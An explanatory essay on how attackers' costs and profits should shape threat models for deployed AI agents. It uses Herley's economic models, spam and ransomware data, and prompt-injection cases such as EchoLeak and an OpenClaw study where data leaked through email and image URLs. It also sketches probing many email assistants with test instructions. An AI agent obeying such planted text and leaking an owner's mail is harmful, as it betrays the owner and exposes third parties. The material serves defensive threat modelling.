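# How attacker economics should shape threat models for deployed AI agents

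## What an agent's threat model has to decide

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a browser, an email account, a shell or a payment service. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Tool use is the part that matters for security, because it lets an agent make mistakes that a chatbot limited to writing text cannot, such as sending a wrong payment.

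A deployment is an agent in use, together with the permissions, data, inputs and users that an organisation gives it. A threat model is a statement of which attackers the deployment must withstand, what they want, what they can do and what they can spend. Someone has to decide these things because defending a deployment costs money and usually makes the agent less useful.

Many organisations assume they will face only attackers who use cheap, untargeted attacks, because targeted attacks have been too expensive to be common. This assumption depends on attackers' costs and earnings, so an organisation can test it for its own deployment. AI is changing some of those costs.

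### Why an agent can obey a stranger

Suppose an assistant can read its owner's email and send email on the owner's behalf. An unknown sender emails the owner a message containing hidden instructions to forward sensitive messages from the inbox to an outside address, and the assistant follows them. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent obeys it as an instruction.

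The attack works because the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and the text of the emails into a single prompt. The model only predicts what text comes next and has no inherent way to tell instructions from data in that prompt, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

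David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine treats the visitor's input only as a value. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to favour its instructions, marking untrusted passages, or scanning for suspicious text, but David C doubts that anything will remove the risk altogether. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider manipulates into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

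Prompt injection can also be direct, where the attacker types instructions to the agent. The email case is indirect, which greatly increases the number of possible attackers, because anyone who can get text in front of the agent can try it. For an email assistant, that means anyone who has the address. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites EchoLeak, a flaw reported in mid-2025 that let a crafted email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

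*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant meets all three by design. Removing any one of them stops the forwarding attack. For example, the owner could let the assistant read mail only from known senders or send mail only to approved recipients. Either restriction also makes the assistant less useful, so the owner needs to know which attackers it is meant to stop.

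### The parts of a threat model

A usable threat model fills in six things. For the email assistant they might look like this:

| Part | What it settles | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What the organisation wants to protect | The contents of the inbox; the owner's credibility as a sender |
| Attacker | Who might go after it | A fraudster, a customer, a competitor |
| Motive | What that person gains | Money, commercial advantage, revenge |
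| Capability | What the attacker knows and can do | Can copy a published attack, or can write new ones and rehearse them on a copy of the assistant |
| Budget | What the attacker will spend on this victim | One message, or a month of work |
| Entry point | Where the attacker's text reaches the agent | A message body, an attachment, a linked web page |

The attacker's row determines most of the others. If the attacker is a fraudster who sends the same stock injection to every address on a list, a filter that recognises the text is enough, since the fraudster has no reason to rewrite it for one inbox. A competitor who wants this inbox in particular will rewrite the text until it passes, so the filter only delays the attack. Allowing the assistant to send only to approved recipients works better, because the limit holds however persuasive the email is. But if the attacker can take over an approved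 recipient's account, that limit fails too, and the owner may have to confirm every outgoing message or keep sensitive mail out of the assistant's reach.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through a deployment much like this one. A lone developer runs an online booking business and uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to handle customer support email. The agent can also run shell commands and query the customer database. The threat model includes three kinds of human attacker: a malicious customer with little technical skill, a moderately skilled competitor, and an opportunistic outsider who plants instructions on web pages the agent may visit. It also includes accidents, since an agent can wreck a database with no attacker involved. The method compares each attacker's capability with the skill that a route into the system requires. A route that requires high skill gets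 a low score for an unskilled attacker and a high score for an expert, so the same vulnerability can be minor or serious depending on which attackers are in scope.

In the default configuration, even the low-skilled customer could steal other customers' records by sending a malicious email, a risk rated 9, the highest rating. Confining the agent's shell commands to a sandbox with no network access left the rating at 9, because the agent could still send the records by email. It could also put them in the web address of an image in its chat reply to the developer, whose chat program would fetch the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker's server. The rating fell to 3 only with a list of permitted email recipients and a step that removed such image addresses from the agent's replies. The likelihood of the injection itself stayed high throughout, because the agent's job is to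 read customers' email.

### Opportunistic, targeted and adaptive attackers

An opportunistic attack is a cheap, general attack launched at many potential victims, and it harms whoever it happens to work on. In a targeted attack, the attacker spends effort on a chosen victim. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) makes much the same distinction: un-targeted attackers go after as many devices, services or users as they can and do not care who the victim is, whereas a targeted attack could take months to prepare.

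A respectable argument supports the belief that most people face only opportunistic attackers. Traditional security thinking imagines one defender and one determined attacker who tries everything, so the defender must block every possible attack. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, pointed out that this cannot describe everybody's situation. With two billion people online, even two million criminals would each have a thousand users to target. Most users neglect most precautions and escape regular harm, which would be hard to explain if each had a determined attacker. Herley accepted the traditional model for high-assurance settings, but objected that nobody had said clearly when to abandon it or what to use instead.

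"We face only opportunistic attacks" claims both that attackers do not care which victim they get and that they put little effort into each one. These claims are easy to conflate. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, for instance, uses "targeted" to mean attacks that need effort per user. That was fair shorthand while effort meant human hours, since hardly anyone would spend a week on a victim they had not picked.

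Official guidance distinguishes more sharply between an attacker's choice of target and his effort. The NCSC paper separates who is singled out from whether the attacker uses "commodity" tools, available to anyone, or "bespoke" ones built for the purpose. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting on separate scales. An adversary who picks a class of valuable organisations and then looks for targets of opportunity within it rates low on the targeting scale. The simple division into opportunistic and targeted attackers doesn't fit this adversary well, because he cares which class he attacks but not which organisation within it.

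AI can increase the effort attackers put into each victim even if they still don't choose particular people to attack. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, observe that attackers have had to choose between doing much work on one valuable victim and using the same crude attack on millions. Ordinary ransomware takes the second approach. It encrypts the files on every machine it reaches and demands payment for their return, whether or not those files are what the victim would pay most to protect. A language model could instead read each victim's messages and look for whatever that person would pay most to keep secret. In a test on half a million emails from Enron employees, a model working without human help found evidence of an executive's affair with a colleague. Yet the attacker Carlini and colleagues have in mind is a cybercrime group that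 wants as many profitable victims as possible and doesn't care who they are.

Something similar could happen to the email assistant. An attacker could send the same probing message to ten thousand assistants, then have a model read any replies and write a follow-up to fit each inbox, with the right supplier's name and the amount of an invoice that is actually due. A small firm could therefore face a tailored attack even if its owner was right that nobody would bother to single it out.

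According to the NCSC, attackers generally try commodity tools first, even when they have a specific victim in mind. A crude attack in the logs is therefore weak evidence that the sender didn't care whom it reached.

### Failure on average and failure in the worst case

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack in response to it. Much testing leaves out such attackers. A developer runs a fixed set of known attacks against the agent, counts how many succeed, and reports an average failure rate. A worst-case guarantee, by contrast, is an assurance that a stated harm cannot occur, whatever an attacker within a stated scope does.

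Suppose a filter on the email assistant stops 99 of every 100 injections in a test. An opportunist who sends one message to each of ten thousand such assistants gets into about a hundred inboxes, so any given owner has a 1% chance of being affected. Many owners could accept that risk. But an attacker who wants one particular inbox might send it 300 different messages. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer. By contrast, if ordinary code outside the model lets the assistant send email only to addresses on the owner's list, the assistant will not email the inbox to a stranger, however many messages the attacker sends.

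However, the guarantee covers only one harm through one channel, and it assumes that the attacker cannot edit the list or read the mail of anyone on it. The image trick in the OpenClaw study would bypass it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success, showing how little an average can reveal about the worst case. They deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power because they were testing whether a defence can be broken at all, not how hard it is to break. By their standard, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours offers no real computational security. Those 24 hours still matter to an organisation's threat model, because they might deter a thief who expects to make fifty dollars from an inbox but would hardly delay one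 who expects to redirect a company's payroll.

The NIST manual allows both approaches. An organisation estimates how likely someone is to launch an attack and how likely the attack is to do harm once launched, then chooses a rule for combining the two estimates. One permitted rule drops the estimate of launching and assumes that somebody will try any attack that could do harm. An organisation that adopts this rule is looking for worst-case guarantees, while one that keeps both estimates needs evidence about attackers, and there is a sensible order for considering that evidence.

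A threat model starts with profit, because an attacker who wants money has no reason to continue once an attack costs more than it is expected to bring in. Most of what is known about those costs dates from when people did the work, so the organisation next has to adjust its estimate for automation. The result is still an estimate, and the organisation should check it against real attacks. It can then classify the deployment by whether anyone would spend real effort attacking it, including people the profit estimate leaves out because they want secrets or revenge more than money. It chooses defences last, because an email filter that is adequate for one class of deployment is nearly worthless for another.

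## Calculating whether an attack pays

Between 2010 and 2014, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out what criminals' need for profit means for the people they attack. An organisation can use his calculation to judge which attacks on its agent it doesn't need to defend against, provided it knows what the calculation leaves out.

In the traditional model, a defender must block every attack, and one who leaves a single hole open is no safer than one who leaves them all open. This makes partial precautions worthless and leaves no way to rank threats. Herley granted that hardly anyone believes the strict version. A popular textbook softens it by advising people to protect things in proportion to their value, but that advice gives no basis for choosing which attacks to ignore. Herley looked for one in the attacker's costs and revenue.

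### What the attacker has to pay for

A thief has three jobs: choosing a target, getting in, and turning access into money. Each has a cost, and the thief makes a profit only if

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attack and C is the average cost. The average has to include the failures. Suppose an attack earns $1,000 when it works, and it works one time in 50. It brings in $20 per attempt on average, so a thief who spends $30 per attempt will lose money, even though some victims really do lose $1,000.

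The traditional model applies in two extreme cases, when the gain is unlimited or the cost is zero. No gain is unlimited, but people often treat the cost of cybercrime as zero because a script can attack thousands of people for almost nothing. Herley replied that if any attack were free, criminals would run it against everyone all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. Servers and software cost money to set up, and a script that finds dozens of victims today may find none tomorrow because it has already reached the easy ones.

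Much of the cost of an attack comes at the end, when the thief has to move the money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password usually needs a "money mule", an accomplice who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule can make only one or two transfers before the bank notices. The thief's income is therefore limited by how many mules he can recruit, and stealing more passwords adds little to it.

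An attacker who tricks an email assistant into forwarding its owner's inbox is in a similar position, because he still has to find something in the inbox that he can sell or use. An agent with permission to make payments saves him some of that work, but he must still move the money out of reach before somebody reverses the payment.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

Costs also differ in how they grow. An attack is scalable if its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then

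C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

so doubling the number of targets adds very little to the bill. Phishing emails, viruses and web pages that infect visitors' browsers all fit. With a non-scalable attack, C(N) is proportional to N, and twice as many targets cost twice as much. Any attack that needs work on each target is non-scalable, such as finding out where someone went to school in order to answer a security question, or getting close enough to read a screen. Most kinds of attack are of this sort. People mostly see the scalable ones, because those reach everybody.

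*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* compares how many people mass and individual attacks can reach for the same money. In one documented spam campaign, the spammers sent 350 million emails and took in about $2,800. If they broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. An attacker who spent that sum on an hour of minimum-wage work per target would reach 386 people, while the spammers reached about 900,000 times as many.

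Tailoring an attack to each target raises the success rate, but not by nearly enough to close that gap. In one experiment, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% fell for a personalised one, 4.5 times the rate. The spammers earned about 0.0008 cents per email, so multiplying their earnings by 4.5 would have added less than three thousandths of a cent. Personalising an email would have had to cost less than that to be profitable, which ruled out any human work in 2010.

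Mass attackers also reduce what everyone else earns from stealing the same thing, because they flood the market with stolen passwords or hijacked computers and the price falls. An hour's work on one victim still costs the same, so an attacker who works by hand has to target people who are worth much more than average. This pays only if value is concentrated in a few people and he can see who they are. Otherwise he does better by automating, in which case "you attack everyone as often as possible," as Herley said in a talk covered in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

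### Why a crowd is hard to rob

Even a scalable attack can lose money. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) observed that about 20% of people used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, while fewer than 5% had an account hijacked in a given year. If security were only as good as its weakest link, many more of those people would have had their accounts hijacked.

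The weakest link matters to an attacker who wants one particular person. He looks for the method with the best chance of success per dollar against that person, and if she has one bad habit he will use it. A mass attacker chooses one method and tries it on N people. He profits if

(1 − p) · (s₁G₁ + s₂G₂ + … + s_N G_N) > C(N)

where s is each person's chance of succumbing to that method, G is what the attacker would gain from that person, and p is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the theft. The sum covers everybody he attacks, including all the people for whom the method fails. He is up against the combined precautions of the whole crowd, which economists call a sum-of-effort defence.

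Florêncio and Herley supposed that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, that a program could discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it could discover the bank username for 1%. An attacker would then get into one account for every million people he tried, and if that account held $100, he would earn $100. But the attack is easy, so other criminals will try it too, and all of them will break into the same few accounts. If 100 criminals try it, each makes an average of $1 per million people. These percentages are guesses, but the structure is realistic. A weakness becomes unprofitable to exploit when the attacker needs several uncommon things to be true of the same target and can't tell in advance which targets those are.

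Careless people therefore benefit from other people's care. If nearly everyone picks a strong password, guessing passwords stops paying, and the last person to use "abcdefg" escapes attack too. Even large numbers of careless people can escape if they are careless in different ways. In one of Herley's calculations, an attacker found it worthwhile to attack 34% of the viable targets when they all shared one weakness. When the same number of targets was split among 20 different weaknesses, the figure fell to about 2%.

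AI agents may get less protection from safety in numbers. If thousands of firms install the same email assistant with the same default settings, a message that fools one assistant has a good chance of fooling the others, and the attacker can test it on his own copy first. A firm that relies on this protection should therefore ask how many others share its exact setup.

An attack also has to pay better than the alternatives. Researchers showed how to use a stolen European bank card without its PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to bother, because European shops also accepted American cards, which had no PIN. But if the easier targets improve their security, thieves may turn to an attack they ignored for years.

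### Finding the targets worth attacking

An attacker with a cost per target can't afford to attack everyone, so he has to guess which targets will be profitable. A target is viable if the attack would succeed and yield more than it costs. Wealth alone doesn't make a target viable. Herley pointed out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) that the richest people in the world are easy to identify, but attacking them isn't a reliable way to make money. The density, d, is the fraction of the population that is viable for a given attack.

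Suppose a fraudster wants firms' email assistants to send customers invoices that carry his bank details. He spends C = $500 on each firm, studying it and writing an injection to suit it. When the fraud works he clears G = $10,000, after paying for the attempt and for the cash-out. When it fails he loses the $500. His break-even success rate is

T = C / G = 500 / 10,000 = 1/20

since one success pays for 20 failures. (Strictly, that makes one success in 21 attempts. The difference is negligible when G is much larger than C.)

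The fraudster picks firms by some visible sign, such as a website that boasts of AI-run billing. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable firms that show the sign. The false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable firms that show it too. Among N firms, he attacks d · tp · N viable ones and gains G from each. He also attacks (1 − d) · fp · N non-viable ones and loses C on each. He makes a profit if

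d · tp · N · G > (1 − d) · fp · N · C

Dividing both sides by d · fp · N · G gives

tp / fp > (C / G) · (1 − d) / d

When d is small, 1 − d is almost exactly 1, which leaves the targeting condition in the form Herley gave it:

tp / fp ≥ T / d

Now suppose one firm in 10,000 is viable. T/d is then 1/20 divided by 1/10,000, or 500, so the sign must be 500 times as common among viable firms as among the rest.

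The totals for a million firms, of which only 100 are viable, show why. If the fraudster attacked them all, he would gain $1 million and lose about $500 million. Suppose instead that he attacks only firms with a sign found at half of the viable firms and at one in 1,000 of the others, a ratio of exactly 500. He gains $500,000 from 50 viable firms and loses $500,000 on about 1,000 non-viable ones, so he breaks even. If the sign were found at one in 100 of the non-viable firms, he would lose about $5 million to gain the same $500,000.

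To show how hard such ratios are to achieve, Herley compared them with medical tests. Mammograms correctly flag about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5. For decisions to remove an appendix, the ratio is 7.8. Doctors reached these figures after decades of work and millions of cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's difficulty, because a doctor has to catch most cancers, whereas a fraudster can ignore most viable firms and attack only the few that look most promising.

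A curve can show the trade-off between those two aims. Suppose the fraudster scores each firm on everything he can see about it, and attacks those above a cut-off. He attacks nobody if the cut-off is very high, so tp and fp are both zero. As he lowers it, both rise until he is attacking every firm and both equal 1. The graph of tp against fp is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the score is any good, the curve climbs steeply at first, because the top-scoring firms include the highest proportion of viable ones, and then flattens out.

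On this graph, the targeting condition is a straight line from the origin with slope T/d. The fraudster makes money only on the part of the curve above that line. As viable firms become rarer, the line gets steeper and he has to move towards the bottom left corner, where he attacks very few firms and misses most of the viable ones.

Herley calculated how far a profit-maximising attacker would retreat. He assumed the gain is 20 times the cost, as it is for the fraudster. He also assumed that the scores follow bell curves and that a viable target outscores a non-viable one 95% of the time. The last column applies his results to a population of a million.

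| Viable targets | Share of viable targets attacked | Victims per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68.3% | 6,830 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30.1% | 301 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.5% | 6.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.61% | 0.06 |

When the share of viable targets falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the number of victims falls by a factor of 46. Most viable targets then escape attack, though all of them would have paid if attacked.

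The result depends heavily on how well the attacker can score people. When one person in 10,000 is a viable target, an attacker whose score is right 90% of the time would attack only 0.6% of viable targets. At 99% accuracy, he would attack about 40%. Herley doubted that attackers could reach such accuracy when victims are rare. To learn what victims look like, an attacker needs many examples of them, and he can't find many until he knows what they look like. Criminals are also unlikely to pool their data, because they compete for the same victims.

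Bad luck can ruin an attacker even when the odds are in his favour. If the fraudster starts with $10,000, he can afford 20 attempts. With one attempt in 21 succeeding, there is a 38% chance that all 20 fail and he goes broke. A cautious attacker will therefore want better odds than T = C/G. Herley gave the example of an attack that gains 1,000 times its cost, against a population in which one target in 10,000 is viable. T/d is only 10, but an attacker who can't afford more than 20 attempts without a success needs a ratio of about 500.

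### Why the scammers say they are from Nigeria

Some attackers get potential victims to sort themselves. In the Nigerian letter scam, a stranger emails to offer a share of a fortune, then asks for money to release it. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Mentioning Nigeria seems foolish because most people have heard of this scam, and scammers who invent the rest of the story could presumably name another country.

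Herley's explanation is that the scammer wants most people to ignore him. Sending the first email costs him almost nothing per person, but once someone replies, he has to keep up a correspondence, perhaps for weeks, and he earns nothing if the person becomes suspicious before paying. A more believable email would bring more replies from people who would eventually pay, but it would also bring many more from people who would waste his time and then back out. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the very gullible, who are the people he wants.

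In the targeting condition, the letter lowers fp at almost no cost. It combines a scalable attack with a non-scalable one, using the first to find victims for the second. Herley inferred this from the wording of the letters and had no scammers' accounts to check it against, so the explanation is plausible but not proven. The method would suit an attacker of AI agents very well. He could send a harmless test instruction to thousands of email assistants and spend effort only on those that obeyed it. If an assistant answers strangers automatically, its reply would identify it as a target, and its owner might never know.

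### Where the calculation can mislead

The calculation applies only to attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley exclude those moved by revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, those who know the victim, and advanced persistent threats (skilled groups that pursue one target for a long time). Allodi and colleagues (2015) argue in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* that such attackers are hard to fit into any general model because nobody can predict their motives and targets in advance, and there is little or no data to test a model against.

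In one of Herley's examples, hackers spent several hours breaking into the accounts of Mat Honan, a technology journalist, and wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't emptied his bank account. Herley replied that Honan was almost certainly wrong to think they could have, because turning that access into money would have been very hard. That may be true, but the hackers still put in those hours and did that damage for no profit. An organisation whose agent can delete a database should not take much comfort from knowing that nobody would profit from deleting it.

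A second difficulty is that nobody can observe d or G directly. An attacker learns them by trial and error, and mistakes are expensive. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker overestimates how common viable targets are by a factor of ten and the gain relative to cost by a factor of five, and he believes his score is right 99% of the time when the true figure is 90%. His return is about 1/7,000 of what he expected. Such an attacker will eventually give up, but the people he attacks in the meantime are still victims. The calculation is therefore better at predicting which attacks will last than which attacks somebody will try.

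The defender knows even less. An organisation that puts d at one in 10,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and in the fraudster's case T/d could then be anywhere from 50 to 5,000. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore model a defender who is unsure which attacks are cheapest for the attacker. They find that it can be rational to spend too little on security at first and fix each weakness after someone exploits it. This makes sense only for an organisation that can survive the first loss, unlike a clinic whose agent could publish every patient's records.

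A third problem is that attackers who use stolen infrastructure don't pay its full cost. According to Herley, criminals could buy access to compromised computers in rich countries for about $100 to $180 per thousand, while the owners paid for the electricity and internet connection. But if $450 of the fraudster's $500 goes on human labour, free computing lowers T only from 1/20 to about 1/22. Software that could do the labour would save much more, and Carlini and colleagues argue that language models can now scale up targeted attacks that used to need human experts.

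The other inputs can change too. When Herley wrote, he counted ransomware as one possible strategy among others, which worked best on people without good backups. Since then cryptocurrency has made ransoms easier to collect, and August and colleagues (2025) credit it with shifting criminals from older attacks to extortion. Anyone who had dismissed ransomware by using the old figures in the same formula would have been badly wrong.

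### Which attacks an organisation may neglect

Herley kept the traditional model for high-assurance settings. For everyone else, his advice depends on the type of attack. Scalable attacks reach everybody, so anyone with an email address has to defend against them. Similarly, an AI agent's threat model should include any injection an attacker can copy and send to thousands of agents, however unimportant the deployment seems.

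Non-scalable attacks are the ones defenders might neglect. An attack is a smaller threat if attackers can't tell viable targets from the rest, if viable targets are very rare, or if access is hard to turn into money. Herley gave the example of an attacker who gets close enough to read a screen or a keyboard. He guessed that perhaps one device in 100,000 would be worth the effort. An attacker who needs one success in 20 would then have to find signs that are 5,000 times more common among those devices than among others, which Herley implied would take unusual skill.

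Herley also listed email accounts among the assets that are hard to turn into money, because the average account is worth little. That judgement needs revisiting for email assistants, because a language model can now search a stolen inbox for anything valuable.

An organisation can also apply the targeting condition to itself, since it can see most of what an attacker sees. Suppose a firm names its finance director online, publishes its AI agent's email address, and advertises that the agent pays its suppliers. Fraudsters can search for these three signs. If few other firms show all three, the average density for all firms is a poor guide to this firm's risk. Herley thought groups that attackers can pick out this way should spend more on defence, while the rest of the population has little reason to.

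He expected people to make mistakes in these judgements, and his rule for correcting them was to give attacks that are clearly succeeding priority over attacks that merely look possible. If criminals are making money from small businesses or personalised phishing emails, then those businesses and the recipients of those emails need more protection, regardless of earlier calculations.

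## What the cybercrime record says about who gets attacked

If Herley's model is right, mass attacks should earn very little per target, and criminals should find it harder to collect money than to break in and should do no more work than they have to. Studies of crime up to about 2015 support these predictions. Since then, ransomware and payment fraud have given criminals a reason to spend days on a single organisation, and many of the organisations they attack this way are ones nobody would have thought of as special targets.

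### What spammers earned

The spam campaign that Herley compared with attacks by hand comes from a 2008 experiment in which researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely). Storm's operators sent orders to the hijacked computers through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran some of those machines. They changed the links in the outgoing spam so that anyone who clicked reached a copy of the advertised pharmacy site, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money.

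Over 26 days, mail servers accepted about 83 million of the 348 million emails. These led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million emails sent. Together the purchases would have brought in about $2,700. The researchers controlled only about 1.5% of the botnet, so they scaled up their result to estimate that its pharmacy spam could bring in about $3.5 million a year. An IBM representative had put the botnet's earnings at close to $2 million a day.

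Even this modest income depended on owning the botnet. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million emails, so a pharmacy that paid for delivery would have spent about ten times what the campaign brought in. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were probably sending the spam for themselves rather than for paying clients.

Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that asked people to download a program, which would add their computer to the botnet. The researchers substituted a harmless program, and one person ran it for every 265,000 emails sent. Per email, people therefore ran the program about 47 times as often as they bought pills.

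Several of the same researchers later measured the trade as a whole. In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues estimated sales by placing test orders, since many shops behind spam numbered their orders in sequence. If a test purchase on Monday is order 1,000 and another on Tuesday is order 1,900, other customers placed 899 orders in between. With about 200 test orders in 2010 and 2011, they found that seven pharmacy businesses together received more than 82,000 orders a month, and three sellers of counterfeit software more than 37,000. At the prices they estimated, the ten businesses together took in a little under $10 million a month.

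The method counts every attempted order, including those that a bank then refused, but leaked accounts from the payment processor of a pharmacy called Rx–Promotion made it possible to check one result. They recorded $609,000 in sales over 27 days, or about $58 for each order the researchers had counted, compared with their estimate of $57. After refunds, processing fees and the spammers' commission of roughly 40%, the pharmacy had 44% of the money left to cover the pills, the staff and any profit.

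### Why access was worth so little

The prices criminals charged each other suggest that few of them could turn access into money. Herley quoted prices of 10 to 18 cents for an infected computer in a rich country. A criminal who expected to make a dollar from the average machine would not have sold it for 18 cents, unless he could sell it many times. Stolen bank passwords reportedly sold for less than a cent per dollar in the account, which Herley attributed to the shortage of money mules.

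Pill sellers needed a bank that would accept card payments, but they didn't need mules, because their customers paid willingly. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced the business from spam email to delivery. They collected three months of spam, visited the sites it advertised and made more than 100 purchases to learn who registered the sites, hosted them and processed the payments.

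Spammers could replace most of what they needed cheaply. Domain names could cost less than a dollar each, and thousands of companies would host a website. But just three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods that Levchenko and colleagues studied, and a seller who lost his bank needed days or weeks to arrange another. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had switched banks, but only one of the banks was new to the study. The researchers concluded that American card issuers could badly damage the trade by refusing to settle payments with a few foreign banks.

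The studies of spam and stolen passwords agree that breaking in was the easy part, and that a shortage of ways to get paid protected many people with poor security. Those people don't control this protection, and it disappears if criminals find another way to collect.

### Attackers reuse what works

Attackers ignore most of the thousands of new software vulnerabilities that researchers publish every year, though each one is in principle a way in. In 2024 the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, reviewed data from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public project that estimates how likely attackers are to use each known vulnerability. The institute found recorded attacks on only about 6% of all published vulnerabilities.

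The work-averse attacker model of Allodi and colleagues offers an explanation. Turning a vulnerability into a working attack takes a lot of work the first time, but repeating the attack takes almost none. A criminal whose existing attack still works on enough computers has little to gain from building another. The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Attack records from the security company Symantec fitted these predictions.

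An organisation can use this to decide what to fix first, but it doesn't show that 94% of vulnerabilities are safe to leave alone. The records cover attacks that security products noticed, which are mostly mass attacks. An attack that uses an obscure vulnerability against a single company may never appear in them. Attackers' reluctance to build new attacks also depends on how much work it takes, so it should weaken if the work gets easier.

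### Why loss estimates disagree

In 2009 AT&T's chief security officer told the US Congress that cybercriminals made more than $1 trillion a year. In 2012 Ross Anderson and colleagues published the first systematic study of what cybercrime costs, and they repeated it in 2019. Both times they found that crimes that exist only because of computers cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, far less than people spent defending against them. In one of their examples, which Herley also cites, a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million.

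Some of the inflated figures come from surveys. In a 2004 poll of 6,000 people in six countries, 13% said they had bought pharmaceuticals advertised in spam. Kanich and colleagues point out that this rate would mean more than 30 million customers in the United States alone. The seven pharmacies they studied received about a million orders a year worldwide.

Surveys go wrong in this way because the behavior they measure is rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 has bought pills from a spammer, and one in 50 of the others mistakenly says they have. The survey's estimate would be about 2.1%, 21 times the true figure. Buyers who forget their purchases can't cancel this out, because there are so few buyers.

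In surveys of losses, one large answer can also outweigh thousands of small ones. If one person in a survey of 6,000 reports losing $50,000, and the researchers scale the result up to 200 million adults, that answer adds about $1.7 billion to the national total. Nobody checks whether the answer is true, and no respondent can report a negative loss to offset it. Herley wrote that bad statistics had made widely circulated estimates of cybercrime losses wrong by orders of magnitude.

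Complaint counts avoid the scaling but leave out victims who don't file a complaint. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers crimes reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. According to SecurityWeek, the centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, up from $16.6 billion the year before. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the 2025 losses. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive to get a payment sent to the wrong account, accounted for about $3 billion.

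The FBI's total for ransomware was just $32.3 million, CyberScoop reported. That cannot be close to the real figure. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that victims worldwide paid about $820 million in ransoms that year, and its estimate leaves out the cost of lost business. The Record put the economic damage from a single ransomware attack, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, at more than $2.5 billion. An organisation that ranked its threats by the FBI's totals would put ransomware near the bottom.

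### How criminals got round the cash-out problem

A thief who steals a company's files may never find a buyer for them, but a ransomware gang sells them back to the company, which values them far more than anyone else would. Cryptocurrency lets the gang collect payment without a money mule or a cooperative bank, and the victim can't reverse it.

The gang still has to turn the cryptocurrency into money it can safely spend, but it can pay others to do this. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, and by 2025 they were using nearly 1,800 cryptocurrency wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier.

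Business email compromise gets past the bank because a real customer makes the payment on purpose. Most of this fraud still goes by wire transfer, so the criminal needs an account to receive the money and may lose the money if the victim notices quickly. The need for mules still limits criminals, but they now get more out of each one by targeting organisations, because a mule who can be used only once is much more useful for a $100,000 transfer than for a $1,000 one.

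### What a ransom attack brings in

Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, publishes quarterly figures from its own cases. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from Coveware's parent company Veeam, reports that 28% of victims paid in early 2024. The share rose to 36% in the next quarter, then fell to a record low of 19% by the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) extends the figures to the third quarter.

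| Quarter | Median payment | Average payment | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $325,000 | $592,000 | 20% |
| Q1 2026 | about $300,000 | about $680,000 | 23% |
| Q2 2026 | $150,000 | $1,881,000 | 19% |
| Q3 2026 | $400,000 | $1,025,000 | just over 20% |

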